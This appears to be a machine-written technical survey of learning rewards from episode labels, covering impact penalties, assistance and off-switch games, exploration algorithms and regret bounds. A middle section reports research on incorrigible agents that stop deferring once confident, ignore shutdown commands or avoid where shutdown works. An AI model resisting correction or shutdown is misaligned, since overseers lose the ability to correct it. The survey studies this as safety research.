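The kitchen robot that has made its dough should wait for the person, because baking a cake would rule out toast. If the robot is 90% sure that the person wants cake, baking now is worth 9 and waiting for a definite answer is worth 10, so it should wait as long as the delay reduces that value by less than 1. An exact planner makes this comparison without any special rule, but a robot without such a planner needs a substitute.

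The dough example comes from Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*. They measure how much an action $a$ reduces the agent's ability to earn reward later, compared with doing nothing ($\varnothing$), and average over the belief:

$$\text{Impact}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_r\big[\max\big(Q_r(s,\varnothing) - Q_r(s,a),\, 0\big)\big].$$

$Q_r(s,a)$ is the highest total reward the agent can get under candidate $r$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The agent chooses the action with the highest $Q(s,a) - \lambda\,\text{Impact}(s,a)$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight on keeping options open.

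If the person is equally likely to want cake or toast, making dough has no impact, since both dishes remain possible. Baking the cake loses 10 if the person wanted toast, so its impact is 5. With $\lambda = 1$, baking scores 5 − 5 = 0 and waiting scores 5, so the robot stops after making the dough.

Earlier methods for limiting an agent's impact subtracted a penalty from the reward during planning. The plan of making dough and then a cake would be worth 0, so the robot would have no reason to start. Krasheninnikov and colleagues apply the penalty only when the agent chooses its next action, so the agent can begin a plan that it may not finish.

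The formula does not depend on whether the robot will ever get an answer. Even if nobody were ever coming home, the robot would still score waiting at 5 and baking at 0, so it would wait indefinitely without using the dough, whereas the exact planner would bake something.

The options an agent protects also depend on which rewards it thinks possible. In one of Krasheninnikov and colleagues' tests, two sources of information conflicted about cake and toast, but both gave a small positive value to pasta, which requires flour that has not yet been made into dough. The agent left the flour alone when its belief included the possibility that only pasta mattered, but not otherwise. These tests used a small simulated kitchen and five runs per method.

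Keeping options open matters less in the strict episodic setting, because the world resets after each episode. A ruined dinner affects only one episode, since the ingredients are replaced before the next. Keeping options open matters more when feedback can arrive during an episode or when damage, such as a broken oven, persists after the reset.

### Why an uncertain agent accepts supervision

A similar calculation gives an uncertain agent a reason to let people correct it. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot is considering an action worth $U$ to a person, but it doesn't know $U$. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off. A rational person allows the action only if $U$ is positive. Compared with the better of the other two choices, letting the person decide gains

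$$\Delta = \min\big\{\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\;\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0) \,\big\}.$$

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

Suppose the garden's owner stands at the gate and can send the robot back to the road. Compared with the road, the garden is worth 4 more if the owner does not mind and 16 less if the owner minds. If the robot is 90% sure the owner does not mind, walking straight in gains 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 16 = 2 on average. Asking first is still better, gaining 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 on average, because an owner who minds will send the robot back.

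An episode label arrives too late to prevent the mistake it describes, but it can help the agent choose better in later episodes. If the label model is right, a free label can't lower the agent's expected return, because the agent could always ignore it, so the agent has no reason to avoid being judged.

The benefit of asking shrinks as the robot grows more certain. At a belief of 0.99, asking gains only 0.16 more than walking in, and at certainty it gains nothing. If the owner sometimes gives the wrong answer, asking is still better as long as the error rate is below 31% at a belief of 0.9, or below 4% at 0.99. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think it can be right to ignore an unreliable person. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery shouldn't offer the child an off switch. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a person first signals a preference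 and the robot then decides whether to defer. If the person makes mistakes, the robot defers only if it is uncertain.

### When the reason disappears

Critics of this approach at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call the loss of this incentive the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes this objection as the institute's reply to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, which developed assistance games. An agent that has learned all it can from people has no further use for their corrections, and it may anticipate this while it is still learning. If it can either be switched off now or watch people until it knows what they want, it will usually prefer to watch and then act on its own conclusions.

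The courier's table contains a small case of this. The road is worth 6 whether or not the owner minds. Permanent shutdown is worth 0, so the robot would calculate that being switched off for good loses at least 6 for every remaining morning under both candidate reward functions. Its uncertainty about the garden gives it no reason to accept a permanent shutdown. It would have a reason only if its continued operation did harm under some candidate reward function.

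If the agent's final belief is correct, its refusal to defer does no harm. But the agent can become certain of something false if it initially gave the true reward zero probability, and then its refusal is dangerous. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes such cases. In one, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 or −50, depending on a hidden fact. One time in ten, a programming error has flipped a sign in the robot's reward function, so it calculates that the bad outcome is worth 54. The faulty robot takes the risky action regardless of what the person tells it or what it believes about the hidden fact. The average result is negative even if the person gives the best possible instructions.

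Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot calculates no benefit from obeying it. Carey found that hard-coding obedience to the command could give the person a positive result, averaging 0.9, but this protection failed when the robot could avoid the place where the command worked.

One reply is that these objections are about the prior. An agent that gives the true reward even a small probability can recover. If the courier starts with a 0.1% probability that the owner minds, each bad garden label multiplies the odds by 9, and after three in a row the road has the higher expected reward. If the probability starts at zero, it stays there, and the courier treats every bad label as an error. But an agent can check for this, because ten bad labels in a row have a chance of one in ten billion if the owner does not mind. After such a run, the agent should suspect that something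 is missing from its list of candidates.

The critics answer that a shutdown command is for cases where the designers got the prior wrong in a way they did not foresee. Carey similarly argues that an agent with checks for a faulty model still can't be corrected for any kind of error the checks don't cover. This seems right. Reward uncertainty gives an agent good reason to accept correction on matters it already doubts, but it is a poor substitute for a shutdown mechanism that works whatever the agent believes. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that an agent maximising a single stream of reward cannot meet a standard set of requirements for accepting shutdown in every problem of a broad class, and proposes separate safety objectives that always take priority over the task.

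The argument also may not apply to large trained networks at all, because it assumes an agent that holds an explicit belief and plans with it. Training only selects weights that score well on the training tasks. Many different networks could do that, including some that would keep no estimate of how unsure they are about the person's goal. For example, AssistanceZero's policy network helps people well without any search, but its performance on houses doesn't show whether it would become cautious when a person wanted something unlike any house it had seen.

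### When the person adapts too

In the work described so far, the person responds by a fixed rule. People also adjust their behaviour to make themselves understood, and two papers from July 2026 analyse assistance games in which the person can do this.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show that a robot can be impossible to correct even when the true goal is among its candidates. A person and a robot are stacking blocks into one of two shapes, A or B. The next block can go on the side or on top. Only the side fits A, but both fit B. A robot that assumes the person is simply working on the task, without trying to signal anything, treats a block on the side as weak evidence. If its probability for A was $b$, it becomes at most

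$$\frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

When $b$ is below one third, this stays below one half, so the robot completes B whatever the person does.

A robot that expects the person to communicate can instead reason that someone who wanted B would have put the block on top, since that fits only B, so a block on the side must mean A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible result for the rest of the game if every goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty. The proof holds in the limit of a perfectly rational person. Good-or-bad verdicts would limit this method, because a single verdict can separate at most two goals.

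*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person and an assistant who play many short rounds together. The goal may change from round to round. In each round, the person sees the current goal and acts, the assistant sees only that action and responds, and both then receive the same reward. The two have to develop a shared code in which the person's actions both earn reward and tell the assistant what to do.

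With ten goals and five actions each, there are $5^{10} \times 5^5$ possible codes (pairs of policies), about 30 billion. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give the first efficient algorithms with a guarantee. Over $T$ rounds, the person and assistant together earn at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the total reward that the best fixed pair of policies would earn, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$. If the person and assistant agree beforehand how to translate sequences of the person's actions into policies for the assistant, the shortfall grows only as $\sqrt{T}$. The researchers also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a share higher than $1 - 1/e$ unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

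Their method works because the person rarely changes policy and the assistant adapts quickly. The assistant sees the exact reward after every round, which gives it more information than most labels would. The method also requires the person to follow an algorithm that recalculates a joint plan from all the earlier goals, which real people are unlikely to do.

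## Exploration rules that learn the reward with bounded loss

By planning over its beliefs, an agent can tell when a poor-looking episode is worth trying for its label, but the calculation soon becomes too large. Under simpler rules, the agent plans one episode at a time as if it knew the reward, and adjusts that reward so that it keeps trying things it knows little about. Researchers have proved limits on the total regret of several such rules.

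### How the best estimate gets stuck

The simplest rule is to follow the best policy for the current estimate of the reward. Suppose the courier starts with a belief of 0.9 that the garden's owner does not mind, and is right. The courier begins in the garden, but one label in ten is wrong. If bad labels ever outnumber good ones, the belief falls to 0.5 and the courier switches to the road, where it never returns to the garden because labels there carry no information about it. The chance of this is 1/9, and every morning afterwards adds 4 to the regret, so expected regret grows in proportion to the number of mornings.

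An optimistic agent plans for the most favourable reward that the evidence still allows. For example, the courier could treat a candidate as possible until its probability falls below 0.05. Starting from a belief of 0.5, it would use the garden until it had received two more bad labels than good ones, which lowers the belief to 0.012.

Posterior sampling uses chance instead of a threshold. It is also called Thompson sampling, after William Thompson, who proposed it in 1933. The agent draws one candidate reward function at random from its belief and follows the best policy for that candidate for a whole episode. At a belief of 0.1, the courier takes the garden on one morning in ten.

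The table gives the average regret of each rule over 1,000 mornings, starting from a belief of 0.5.

| Rule | Owner does not mind | Owner minds |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 4,000 | 0 |
| Optimism with a 5% threshold | about 49 | 40 |
| Posterior sampling | about 19 | about 74 |

Both exploring rules lose a little in each case and avoid the very large loss. The optimistic courier has a 1 in 81 chance of wrongly giving up on the garden for good, which accounts for its loss of 49. Over a million mornings that loss would be about 49,000, so a guarantee for long runs needs a threshold that shrinks over time. Posterior sampling never rules the garden out, but it keeps making occasional garden trips if the owner minds.

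### Optimism from whole-episode scores

Efroni and colleagues adapted both rules to agents that receive one numerical score per episode. Their optimistic algorithm assumes known transitions and uses the least-squares reward estimate $\hat r_k$, the matrix $M_k$ of past visit counts and the margin $\ell_k$ described earlier. Let $d^{\pi}$ be the expected visit counts of policy $\pi$. In episode $k$:

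1. The agent fits $\hat r_{k-1}$ to all the scores so far.
2. It chooses the policy that maximises
$$(d^{\pi})^\top \hat r_{k-1} + \ell_{k-1}\sqrt{(d^{\pi})^\top M_{k-1}^{-1}\, d^{\pi}}.$$
3. It follows that policy for the whole episode and receives a score.
4. It adds the observed visit counts and the score to its data.

The first term in step 2 is the policy's estimated value. The second is a bonus that is large when the policy visits combinations of states and actions that past episodes measured poorly. In the earlier example, the first two episodes visited $x$ and $y$ (score 5) and $y$ and $z$ (score 3). With $\lambda = 0.1$, the square root is then 0.97 for repeating either episode and 3.68 for visiting $x$ and $z$. Any $\ell$ above about 0.8 makes the agent try $x$ and $z$ next, and the score from that episode determines the separate rewards of $x$, $y$ and $z$.

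With high probability, the estimated value plus the bonus is at least the value of the best policy. The chosen policy can therefore fall short of the best one only if its own estimate was too high, and the shortfall is at most twice the bonus. Each episode also adds to $M_k$, which shrinks later bonuses. With $n$ state-action pairs and $\lambda = H$, the square roots add up over $K$ episodes to roughly $\sqrt{nHK}$, while $\ell_K$ is roughly $\sqrt{nH}$. Multiplying them gives a regret of order

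$$\sqrt{nH} \times \sqrt{nHK} = nH\sqrt{K},$$

apart from constants and logarithms.

Step 2 is the hard part. Ordinary planning works backwards from the last step, adding a separate amount for each action, but this bonus can't be split into such amounts. In the example, the square root is 1.96 for visiting $x$ alone and 1.88 for $y$ alone, but only 0.97 for visiting both, because the agent already has a score for their sum. The bonus for visiting $y$ therefore depends on whether the episode also visits $x$. Checking every policy is infeasible, since there are $|A|^{|S|H}$ deterministic ones, about $10^{60}$ for ten states, four actions and ten steps. Efroni and colleagues point out that the problem is one of maximising a convex function, which is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on every such problem.

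### Posterior sampling from whole-episode scores

Random draws avoid this problem. Efroni and colleagues' second algorithm also assumes known transitions, and replaces the bonus with noise:

1. The agent fits $\hat r_{k-1}$ as before.
2. It draws a random vector $\xi_k$ from a Gaussian with mean 0 and covariance $v_k^2 M_{k-1}^{-1}$, and sets $\tilde r_k = \hat r_{k-1} + \xi_k$.
3. It finds the best policy for the reward $\tilde r_k$ by ordinary planning.
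4. It follows that policy for the whole episode, receives a score and updates its data.

The vector $\tilde r_k$ assigns one number to each state-action pair, so planning is as easy as with a known reward. The noise still reflects what the agent knows about combinations of pairs. After the two scored episodes above, a typical draw raises $x$ and $z$ and lowers $y$, or the reverse, and hardly changes the two totals the person has already scored. When the draw favours $x$ and $z$, the agent tries them.

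The draw in step 2 is much wider than an honest belief would be. The Gaussian belief has covariance $\sigma^2 M_{k-1}^{-1}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the scoring error, at most $H/4$ here. The proof uses

$$v_k^2 = 9nH \log\frac{10kH^2}{\delta},$$

where $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. For 40 state-action pairs, ten steps, $\delta = 0.05$ and episode 1,000, this makes the noise about 156 times as wide as the belief. An engineer would probably use far less noise, but the guarantee would then not apply.

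If the agent doesn't know the transitions, it has to explore those too. Efroni and colleagues' third algorithm estimates them from counts. It samples the reward at random, then adds a bonus of about $H/\sqrt{n_k(s,a)}$ for each action to make it optimistic about the transitions, where $n_k(s,a)$ is the number of times the agent has taken action $a$ in state $s$. This bonus does split into a separate term for each step, so ordinary planning still works.

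Generating the noise is the slowest part, and its computing time grows as $n^3$. A variant recalculates the matrix only when its determinant, a measure of how much the agent has learned, has grown by a chosen factor. With 40 pairs, ten steps and a factor of 2, this happens at most about 580 times in 100,000 episodes. Recalculating less often has only a minor effect on the regret bound.

### What square-root regret means in practice

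All three bounds grow with $\sqrt K$. The last column below applies them to a problem with ten states, four actions, ten steps per episode and per-step rewards between 0 and 1. A policy can lose at most 10 per episode in this problem, so a bound is informative only once it falls below $10K$.

| Algorithm | Transitions | Regret bound | Episodes until informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Known | $\lvert S\rvert \lvert A\rvert H\sqrt K$ | 1,600 |
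| Posterior sampling | Known | $(\lvert S\rvert \lvert A\rvert)^{3/2} H\sqrt K$ | 64,000 |
| Posterior sampling with transition bonus | Unknown | $\lvert S\rvert^2 \lvert A\rvert^{3/2} H^{3/2}\sqrt K$ | 6.4 million |

Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The bounds leave out constants and logarithms, so the true thresholds are higher. They are also worst-case bounds for each problem size, and an agent may learn much faster on a typical problem. The bound for unknown transitions assumes at least as many state-action pairs as steps.

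When regret grows as $\sqrt K$, the average loss per episode shrinks as $1/\sqrt K$. If an agent's total loss is 50 after 100 episodes, an average of 0.5, it will be about 500 after 10,000 episodes, an average of 0.05. Cutting the average loss to a tenth takes a hundred times as many episodes, each with its own label. The total loss keeps growing, and the bound does not identify an episode after which the agent makes no more mistakes.

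Regret can grow more slowly if the best actions are clearly better than the rest. Ito, Jamieson and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Stochastic and Adversarial Losses in Episodic MDPs*, give algorithms whose regret grows with the logarithm of the number of episodes when rewards come from a fixed distribution and the transitions are known. When the transitions are unknown, regret grows with the square of that logarithm. These bounds divide by the gap between the best action and the others, so they become weak when two actions are nearly equal. If the rewards change arbitrarily between episodes, the same algorithms still have a regret bound that grows with the square root of the number of episodes.

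Part of the gap between optimism and sampling comes from the proofs, but Du and colleagues also improved the optimistic algorithm. Their version starts with exploratory episodes chosen to measure the least-measured combination of rewards as well as possible. This reduces the main term of the bound to $|S||A|\sqrt{HK}$, and they proved that no algorithm can improve on its dependence on $H$. The algorithm is slow to compute, so they tested it with only three states and five actions.

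These guarantees all require a record of what the agent did. Zhuo, Gupta and Nagarajan (2026), in *Learning Markov Decision Processes under Fully Bandit Feedback*, studied an agent that sees its total score but not the states it visited or the actions it took. Their algorithm has square-root regret, but they proved that the regret must then grow exponentially with the horizon in the worst case.

### Good-or-bad verdicts

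For verdicts, Chatterji and colleagues use the logistic label model and make the agent optimistic about its chance of a good label. The agent knows $d$ numerical features of each trajectory, $\phi(\tau)$, and has to learn their weights. In episode $t$:

1. It fits weights $\hat w_t$ to the verdicts so far and estimates the transitions from counts.
2. It gives every possible trajectory the optimistic score
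$$\min\Big\{\mu\big(\hat w_t^\top\phi(\tau)\big) + \sqrt{\kappa}\,\beta_t\sqrt{\phi(\tau)^\top\Sigma_t^{-1}\phi(\tau)},\; 1\Big\} + \sum_{h=1}^{H-1}\xi_t(s_h,a_h).$$
3. It follows the policy with the highest average score under the estimated transitions.
4. It receives a verdict and updates its data.

The first term is the estimated chance of a good verdict. The second is a bonus for unfamiliar features, where $\Sigma_t$ collects the features of past trajectories, $\beta_t$ is a margin that grows slowly with $t$, and $\kappa$ is the curvature constant that measures how flat the logistic curve can get. The agent caps their sum at 1 because a probability cannot exceed 1. Each $\xi_t(s,a)$ is a bonus for uncertainty about the transitions, and it shrinks as the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ more often.

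With high probability, the regret over $N$ episodes is at most of order

$$\Big[H\sqrt{(H+|S|)|S||A|} + H^2 + \sqrt{\kappa d}\,\big(d^3 + B^{3/2}\big)\Big]\sqrt N + (H+|S|)H|S||A|,$$

where $B$ bounds the length of the weight vector and the formula again omits constants and logarithms. The first two terms in the brackets mostly reflect learning the transitions, and the third reflects learning from the verdicts. Regret here counts lost good verdicts, so it can't exceed 1 per episode. With ten features and $B = 2$, the third term alone is about $9{,}800\sqrt N$, which falls below that limit only after nearly 100 million episodes. The theorem shows that learning is possible and how the regret grows, but it is no guide to how many labels an engineer should budget for.

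Step 3 is again the obstacle. For an agent that maximises good verdicts, the best action can depend on how the episode has gone so far, as in the earlier gamble example, so the algorithm has to consider policies that depend on the whole history. With ten states and four actions, there are about $2.6 \times 10^{15}$ possible histories by the start of the tenth step.

Chatterji and colleagues make planning feasible with two further assumptions. The first is that a trajectory's features are sums of the features of its steps. The estimated chance of a good verdict then depends on the past only through a running total, so the planner can track that total instead of the full history. The second, which they call explorability, requires that features of different steps not overlap and that some policy produce at least $\omega$ of every combination of features. This lets the agent replace the bonus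 for the whole trajectory with a sum of bonuses for its steps. That sum is larger than necessary, as 1.96 + 1.88 was larger than 0.97, but a planner can use it.

The modified algorithm first builds a mixture of exploratory policies. It repeatedly finds the combination of features that appears least in its data and trains a policy to produce it, until it has covered them all. Then, in each episode $t$, it follows this mixture with probability $1/t^{1/3}$ and its optimistic policy otherwise. An approximate planner can find a nearly best optimistic policy in time polynomial in the problem's size.

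The regret then grows as $N^{2/3}$ instead of $\sqrt N$, and the bound includes a factor of $1/\omega$, which is larger when some features are hard to produce. Over a million episodes, the agent uses the exploratory mixture in about 15,000 episodes after the initial phase. Halving the average loss takes eight times as many episodes, compared with four times under square-root growth.

Du and colleagues avoid this trade-off because their agent maximises the return. Ordinary planning is therefore enough, and regret still grows as $\sqrt K$. Saturated labels are still a problem, however. In their simulations, with nine states and 100-step episodes, regret over 30,000 episodes rose steeply as they reduced the number of verdicts per episode from 20 to one.

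### Learning without a reward model

Policy-gradient methods skip the reward estimate altogether. REINFORCE, the simplest, adjusts the policy's parameters in the direction

$$\nabla V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,G(\tau)\sum_{h=1}^{H}\nabla\log\pi(a_h \mid s_h)\right].$$

Each gradient in the sum points towards parameters that make action $a_h$ more likely in state $s_h$. The agent multiplies every gradient by the score of the whole episode, so a high score reinforces every action in the episode, including irrelevant ones and mistakes. These errors average out over many episodes, because an action that makes no difference appears in both good and bad ones. The agent doesn't need to know the transitions or divide the score among the steps. If it scores a good verdict as 1 and a bad one as 0, it maximises the rate of good verdicts.

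The method fails when good episodes are too rare to find by chance. Suppose a robot must choose correctly between two options 20 times in a row, and any mistake gives the episode a score of 0. A robot that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million episodes. Until it succeeds, every score is 0, so every update is 0 and the policy doesn't change. An optimistic agent that knows the transitions would plan a route to the end of the sequence because it had never been there. Efroni and colleagues note that the number of episodes REINFORCE needs can grow exponentially with the horizon. They conjecture that adding an exploration bonus would reduce this to polynomial growth.

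Later work proved guarantees of this kind for related methods. Lancewicki and Mansour (2025), in *Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback*, replace the usual measure of an action, the loss expected from that step onwards, with the loss expected over the whole episode given that the agent takes the action at that step. The two differ only by the average loss on the way to the state, which is the same for every action available there. Both therefore rank the actions identically, and whole-episode scores are enough to estimate the second one. Their estimate for action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$ is

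$$\hat U_h(s,a) = \frac{L}{q_h(s,a) + \gamma}$$

if the agent took that action there, and 0 otherwise. $L$ is the episode's total loss, $q_h(s,a)$ is the probability that the current policy does this at step $h$, and $\gamma$ is a small number that limits extreme values. For example, if the agent takes an action in one episode out of ten and the loss is always 5, the estimate is about 50 in that episode and 0 in the others, which averages to 5. After each episode, the agent multiplies the probability of each action by $\exp(-\eta(\hat U - \hat B))$ and rescales, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\hat B$ is a bonus that favours actions leading to rarely visited parts of the problem.

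With known transitions, the regret is of order $H^2\sqrt{|S||A|K}$ when $|S||A| \ge H^2$, and Lancewicki and Mansour proved that no algorithm can do substantially better in their setting. With unknown transitions, it is of order $H^3|S|\sqrt{|A|K}$. After adjusting for different assumptions about rewards and transitions, this bound is smaller than Efroni and colleagues' by a factor of $|S||A|\sqrt H$, or about 126 in the ten-state example. However, the full bound also includes the term $H^4|S|^3|A|$, which is larger than the main term in that example until about four million episodes.

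The guarantee also holds if the losses change between episodes, as long as the changes are fixed in advance, which could include changes in a person's tastes. Regret then compares the agent with the best single policy over all episodes, so an agent with low regret might still serve the person's latest tastes poorly.

### Tighter bounds and larger problems

In *Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) reduced the bound for rewards that stay the same to order $\sqrt{|S||A|H^3K}$, which is nearly the best possible once there are enough episodes. This bound grows with the square root of the number of states, while Efroni and colleagues' bound for unknown transitions grows with the square of that number. The improvement comes from a tighter margin around the reward estimate and a reference model of the transitions that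 guides exploration.

A regret bound that grows with the square root of the number of states is still too large when the states are camera images. *Near-Optimal Regret in Linear MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (Cassel, Luo and colleagues, 2024) removes the number of states from the bound by assuming that each step's reward and transition probabilities are linear in known features of that step. With $d$ features per step, the paper's main algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{d^5H^7K}$.

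The algorithm combines random draws with optimism. A single draw of the reward may make the best policy look worse than it is, which complicates the proofs for posterior sampling. Cassel and colleagues' agent draws several reward vectors, plans for each and follows the policy with the highest predicted value. A Gaussian draw exceeds its average by at least one standard deviation about 16% of the time, so the chance that none of 40 draws does is about 0.1%. The agent is therefore almost always optimistic, as it would be with the hard-to-compute bonus, but it only has to solve ordinary planning problems. The number of draws it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of episodes.

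Cassel and colleagues also gave the first policy-optimisation method with a regret guarantee for whole-episode scores. It improves several policies in parallel, one for each draw, and gradually shifts towards those with higher predicted values. Unlike Lancewicki and Mansour's method, it estimates a reward. Its regret bound is larger than the main algorithm's by a factor of $H$.

Liu and colleagues have since shown that, for linear rewards and known transitions, the best possible regret from summed scores is of order $d\sqrt{HK}$. Their algorithms for unknown transitions sample the reward and use bonuses for the transitions, as Efroni and colleagues' third algorithm does.

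## How many labelled episodes are needed

The person labelling episodes may care less about regret than about how many episodes they must label before the agent finds a policy whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1, an episode of $H$ steps has a return between 0 and $H$. Setting $\varepsilon = 1$ then allows the policy's return to fall short of the best policy's by up to 1 per episode on average, which is the maximum reward for a single step.

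An agent that saw the reward at every step would get $H$ numbers from each episode, but an episode label gives it only one. Depending on how noisy the label is and how the person combines the steps into a judgement, the agent may need anywhere from hardly any more episodes to exponentially more.

### Covering steps and covering trajectories

Suppose an agent has to learn only from a log of labelled episodes. Each episode consists of 20 choices between two actions, and the policy that produced the log made each choice by tossing a coin. The best action at any given step appears in about half the episodes, but the best complete sequence appears in only about one episode in $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576.

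The usual measure of coverage, $C$, compares the best policy $\pi^*$ with the policy $\mu$ that generated the log, one step at a time. For each step, state and action, we divide the probability that $\pi^*$ is in that state and takes that action at that step by the same probability for $\mu$. $C$ is the largest of these ratios. In the example, $C = 2$, while the same ratio for whole trajectories is about a million.

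Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that under standard coverage assumptions, the difference in difficulty between learning from labels on whole trajectories and learning from step-by-step feedback is at most polynomial in the horizon. They suggest that any larger gap seen in practice probably comes from the algorithms. Step-by-step feedback was conventionally thought to be far easier to learn from because, when people label whole trajectories, the ratio for trajectories seems to be the one that matters.

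Their argument introduced an inequality that Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, use in an improved form. Let $g(s,a)$ be the error in the estimated reward for a step. Then

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_{h} g(s_h,a_h)\Big]\Big)^2 \le H\,C\;\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\Big[\Big(\sum_{h} g(s_h,a_h)\Big)^2\Big].$$

The left-hand side is the squared error in the predicted value of the best policy, and the right-hand side contains the mean squared error in the predicted returns of logged episodes. If predictions for the log are typically off by 0.1, the predicted value of the best policy is off by at most $\sqrt{20 \times 2} \times 0.1$, or about 0.63. An argument based on the trajectory ratio would give a bound of $1{,}024 \times 0.1$, or about 102, which is useless when no return exceeds 20.

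The inequality assumes that the policy that generated the log chose each action from the current state alone, so any beginning that reaches a state can be followed by any ending from that state. Scripted episodes may not allow all of these combinations. In the earlier example, scores for $x$ with $y$ and for $y$ with $z$ did not determine the value of $x$ with $z$, although both steps appeared in the data.

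Jia and colleagues also directly linked the two kinds of feedback. They proved that the advantages of any policy can serve as ideal step rewards if the learner has a verifier or can run episodes onwards from intermediate states. An action's advantage is the expected return after taking it, minus the expected return from that state under the policy. The proof fits the earlier result on potential shaping, because on average advantages differ from the true rewards only by shaping, with the policy's value as the potential. Running episodes from intermediate states would be hard for a robot folding shirts, since it would have to restore a half-folded shirt to the same state repeatedly.

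### Learning from a fixed log

Ren and Xie give an algorithm for this setting called OPAC (outcome-based pessimistic actor-critic). It keeps a policy (the actor) and an estimate of how good that policy is (the critic). It is pessimistic because an agent learning from a fixed log can't try a promising plan to check its value. Suppose that, based on the labels, one plan could be worth anywhere from 2 to 8 and another is worth 5. An exploring agent would try the uncertain plan, but OPAC would favour the one worth 5.

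OPAC starts with a policy that chooses actions uniformly at random. In each of $K$ rounds it does the following:

1. It picks a reward function $r$ and a value function $f$ together, minimising
$$L_{\text{policy}}(f) + \beta\, L_{\text{Bellman}}(r,f) + \beta\, L_{\text{labels}}(r).$$
2. In every state, it multiplies the probability of each action by $\exp(f/\eta)$ and rescales, so actions with higher estimated values become more likely.

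$L_{\text{labels}}$ is the mean squared gap between each label and the sum of the estimated rewards. $L_{\text{Bellman}}$ measures how far $f$ is from satisfying the Bellman equation for the current policy under the estimated rewards. $L_{\text{policy}}$ is the amount by which $f$'s value for the current policy exceeds its value for the logged actions. Minimising $L_{\text{policy}}$ makes OPAC pessimistic, because among the choices of rewards and $f$ that fit the data about equally well, it picks one that gives its own policy a low value relative to the logged actions. At the end, OPAC chooses one of its $K$ policies at random and follows it for a whole episode.

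With high probability, the final policy's loss after $n$ labelled episodes is at most of order $H^2\sqrt{C/n}$. About $H^4 C/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are therefore enough, apart from constants and logarithms. The log has to cover the best policy but need not cover bad ones. The theorem also assumes that:

- each label lies between 0 and $H$ and equals the return on average;
- the true reward function is among the candidates;
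- the value functions are rich enough to represent the result of every planning step, under every candidate reward;
- the algorithm runs for at least $n$ rounds.

### Where the factors of $H$ come from

Ren and Xie proved that no algorithm can do fundamentally better. Their hard problem is a chain with one state per step and two actions, both of which lead to the next state, so there is nothing to learn about the transitions. At each step the right action is worth $(1+\Delta)/2$ and the wrong one $(1-\Delta)/2$. The logged actions are random, so $C = 2$. The label is $H$ with probability $G/H$, where $G$ is the return, and 0 otherwise.

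Changing one action from wrong to right raises the return by $\Delta$, which raises the probability of the high label by only $\Delta/H$. When the two labels are about equally likely, detecting this change takes about $(H/\Delta)^2$ labels. A policy that is wrong at a fixed share of the $H$ steps loses return of order $H\Delta$, so keeping the loss below $\varepsilon$ requires finding the right actions even when $\Delta$ is about $\varepsilon/H$. At that value of $\Delta$, detecting the change takes about $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ labels.

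The same calculation works for other kinds of feedback on the chain.

| Feedback on the chain | Variance of the noise | Episodes needed, in order of size |
|---|---|---|
| A reward of 0 or 1 at every step | 1/4 at each step | $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ |
| The total of those rewards | $H/4$ | $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ |
| One label, 0 or $H$ | $H^2/4$ | $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ |

Adding the rewards up multiplies the number of episodes needed by $H$, and reducing the total to one of two values multiplies it by $H$ again. Ren and Xie report a single extra factor of $H$ because they compare their result with the worst case for step rewards, where earlier work had shown that an agent may need at least $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. Neither exploration nor uncertain transitions can explain the extra episodes needed on the chain, so the increase must come from compressing the reward information.

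The 0-or-$H$ label is in effect a good-or-bad verdict whose chance of being "good" rises linearly with the return, whereas the probabilities in logistic comparisons level off as the difference in returns grows. Ren and Xie extend OPAC to these comparisons by replacing the squared error with a logistic fit. The bound keeps its $H^2\sqrt{C/n}$ term, but multiplied by constants of the comparison model that depend on the horizon. With returns of up to 10 and the standard logistic curve, these constants multiply the number of comparisons in the bound by about 44,000.

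These bounds describe how the number of labels grows in the worst case, but give little information about how many a typical task needs. Doubling the horizon multiplies the number by 16 if $\varepsilon$ stays fixed, or by four if $\varepsilon$ is a fixed fraction of the largest return. The bounds barely constrain the absolute number. For example, with 100-step episodes and 640,000 labels, the lower bound guarantees only that the expected loss on some problem is at least 0.012 out of 100, while the upper bound, with its constants omitted, allows a loss of about 18.

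### When the agent collects its own episodes

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that can explore problems with very many states. They scale rewards so that a whole episode is worth at most 1, which makes $\varepsilon$ a fraction of the largest possible return. Each round of their algorithm has three stages:

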